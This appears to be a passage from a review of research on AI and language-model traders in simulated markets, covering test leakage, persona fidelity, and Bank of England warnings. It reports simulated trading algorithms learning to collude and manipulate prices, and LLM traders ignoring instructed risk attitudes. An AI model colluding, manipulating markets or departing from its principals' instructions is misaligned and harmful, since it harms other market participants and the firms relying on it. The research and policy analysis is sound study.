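Removing one part of a model at a time can mislead when two parts have the same effect. If trend-following and short memory are each enough to cause bubbles, the bubbles remain when only one is removed, and a researcher who tests each separately may conclude that neither matters. Testing every combination avoids this, but each additional part doubles the number of combinations, so five parts that are either present or absent require 32 versions of the model.

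### Models that recognise the experiment

Language-model traders may have been trained on descriptions of the experiment they are taking part in. This could be true of the models Saxena and colleagues used, because the study with people that they repeated dates from 2008. To check, they searched the models' written justifications for telltale keywords. They also showed each model the instructions and asked it to name the experiment, its main result and the height of the bubble.

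| Model | Keywords in its justifications | Identified the experiment | Knew the main result | Knew the bubble's height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, Gemini-3-Flash | yes | yes | yes | no |
| GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4.1 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | no | no | yes | no |
| The other ten | no | no | no | no |

Saxena and colleagues conclude that leakage does not drive the models' main behaviour, since no model could state the height of the bubble and most behaved very differently from people. This is convincing for Qwen3-14B, which formed bubbles but showed no sign of being able to identify the experiment. Saxena and colleagues are more cautious about o3, which also formed bubbles but did identify the study, and they advise against using such models to stand in for people.

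The conclusion is less secure for the three models that priced the share correctly. All three are among the five models, out of fifteen, that showed signs of leakage. If the two traits were unrelated, this would happen only about 2% of the time. The more capable models may be better both at remembering papers and at calculating the fundamental value (3 / 0.05 = 60). But remembering the experiment may also have helped them. Changing the story and the numbers would help to separate these explanations. With a dividend of 4 and an interest rate of 8%, for example, the fundamental value would be 50, but a model that relied on memory might still forecast 60.

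Tests on historical prices have a similar problem, because a model's training text from 2024 may include reports of which shares rose that year. Of the 80 studies of language-model trading systems that Xia and colleagues counted, 50 reported using a test period that came after the period used to develop the system. This precaution does not help if the language model's training text extends into the test period. Only 47 reported including trading costs, and 48 reported guarding against survivorship bias, which arises when a test leaves out companies that have since failed. Some of the others may have taken these precautions without reporting them.

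### Traders that do not follow their instructions

If a researcher tells a language model to be a cautious investor, the simulation's results depend on whether it trades cautiously. Cao and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B in two simulators. They changed only the description of each trader's attitude to risk, in five steps from bold to very cautious, and kept the market information and the trader's starting position the same. Orders should not have grown at any step. In five of the six combinations of simulator and investor type, the average order grew at least once. In one case, it rose from 0.26% to 2.10% of the trader's wealth between the two most cautious descriptions.

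The trader made only ten decisions per description, so a single order worth 18% of its wealth could have caused that jump. But when the researchers described the same attitude to risk in different words, behaviour in 44% of the comparisons differed by more than their threshold for ordinary variation between repeats.

Li and colleagues tested whether a trader's instructions predict when it changes its style. Their 32 traders covered every combination of four personality traits and two starting styles, technical and fundamental. The traders bought and sold five American shares at the recorded prices of 2024 and decided every ten trading days whether to switch styles. A trader averse to losses was expected to keep its style after poor returns, and one prone to herding was expected to join the majority. One sensitive to differences in wealth was expected to switch when the other style had earned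 more, and one sensitive to mispricing was expected to choose the fundamental style when the price was far from value.

The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen trader with the trait scored higher on the matching behaviour than one without it. A trait with no effect would give 0.50.

| Trait | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | DeepSeek | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
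| Herding | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Sensitivity to wealth differences | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Sensitivity to mispricing | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Only loss aversion had a statistically significant effect in all four models. The two values of 0.68 are also significant, but only just. If the other three traits had no effect, 12 tests of them would still produce at least two significant results by chance about 12% of the time.

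Two control experiments make these failures more informative. Traders with fixed rules based on financial theory showed all four effects clearly, so the method can detect them. When the researchers removed the traits and divided the traders into random groups, all four effects disappeared.

Even the success with loss aversion is modest. The score rises when a trader keeps its style after its return has dropped, even if the return is still positive. A trader that never switched would score higher than one that switched after bad periods, so the score does not separate loss aversion from inertia. The failure with mispricing may be partly due to the design, because the four company indicators the traders saw covered debt and cash flow, and none compared the share's price with its value.

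Because trades did not affect prices, the study tests only the traders' behaviour, not its effect on a market. The results still matter for simulations where trades do move prices, because if a market of supposedly herd-prone traders stays calm, herding may be harmless, or the traders may not be herding.

### Evidence from real markets

The collusion found by Dou and colleagues and the manipulation found by Mizuta and by Zhou and colleagues occurred in simulators, so these studies do not show how often learning programs collude or manipulate the market on real exchanges.

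Live trading by language models does not necessarily show how they affect prices. Saxena and colleagues cite Alpha Arena, a 2025 test that gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade in real markets. Such a test can show whether a model makes money, but the sums are too small to have a detectable effect on prices. Under the square-root law, a $10,000 order for a share with a daily trading volume of $1 billion and a volatility of 2% would move the price by about 0.006%.

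Collusion would be hard to detect even among large firms. In a simulation, researchers can calculate what the traders would earn if they competed, but nobody knows this figure for a real market. Researchers could instead compare a firm's profits before and after it adopts a learning algorithm. Suppose the firm's daily profit has a standard deviation three times its average, and collusion raises the average by 10%, about as much as in Dou and colleagues' low-noise market. Detecting the rise reliably would take about 14,000 trading days (56 years) of data from before the change and as many from after it. Pooling data from many firms and shares would shorten this, but firms may adopt such algorithms just when their markets are changing for other reasons.

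Herding is easier to observe but hard to interpret. If many programs sell at once, they may be copying each other, making the same mistake, or responding sensibly to the same bad news. A researcher would have to compare how similarly the programs and other traders respond to the same news, which requires knowing which orders came from learning programs. Ordinary price records do not show this.

### What the Bank of England draws from the simulations

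The Bank of England has warned of the same dangers that appear in the simulations. In November 2026, Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). In its assessment that month, the committee also considered what might happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across firms (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

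These are warnings about what could happen. In October 2025, Hall told MPs that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Parliament's Treasury Committee later accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed, saying it was testing the risks with scenario analysis and simulations of its own, with a focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

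The simulations support Hall's concerns about collusion, volatility and liquidity to different degrees. The mechanism is clearest for collusion, but Dou and colleagues' programs needed at least 20 million periods to settle on their strategies. On volatility, Ross and colleagues found that language models share errors that adding more traders does not remove. The evidence on liquidity is thinner. Gufler and colleagues' learners handled a supply shock badly, largely because their training had not included one, and real programs trained only on calm periods could have the same weakness.

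AI trading could increase or reduce herding. According to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*, a Bank paper warns that firms using similar models and data may take similar positions, but adds that more personalised strategies could reduce herding. In her speech *Agents of change* (2026), Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, called on central banks to adapt fast. The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (2026) quotes her as saying that agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they all respond in the same way to similar prompts. Even models that ignore what other traders do, as Hansen and Lee's mostly did, would trade alike if they received identical signals.

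The Bank of England is studying the problem with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank, the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 reported in *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026). One question is whether markets need circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading if malfunctioning models caused a crash.

Two years earlier, Hall (2024) discussed how AI trading could threaten financial stability in *Monsters in the deep?*. Reuters (2024) quoted him as saying, "Neural networks could learn the value of actively amplifying an external shock." According to the law firm Ashurst, he wanted firms to train such algorithms extensively, test them in simulated markets with other agents, and constrain them with risk limits and with stop-loss limits, which make a trader sell once its losses reach a set level.

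Stop-loss limits protect a firm but can harm the market if many firms set them at the same level. Suppose ten firms each bought 10 shares at 100 and must sell them if the price reaches 95. Bad news lowers the price to 95, so all ten sell. Under Ross and colleagues' price rule with δ = 0.5, their sales lower the price by another 0.5 × 100/10 = 5, to 90, without any further news.

The result of testing a learning algorithm in a simulated market depends on the other traders in the simulation. An algorithm could pass a test among traders who ignore trends, then trade with trend-followers on a real exchange and learn to manipulate prices, as Mizuta's program did. Firms would therefore need to test each algorithm against several kinds of traders and repeat the tests whenever it learns something new.
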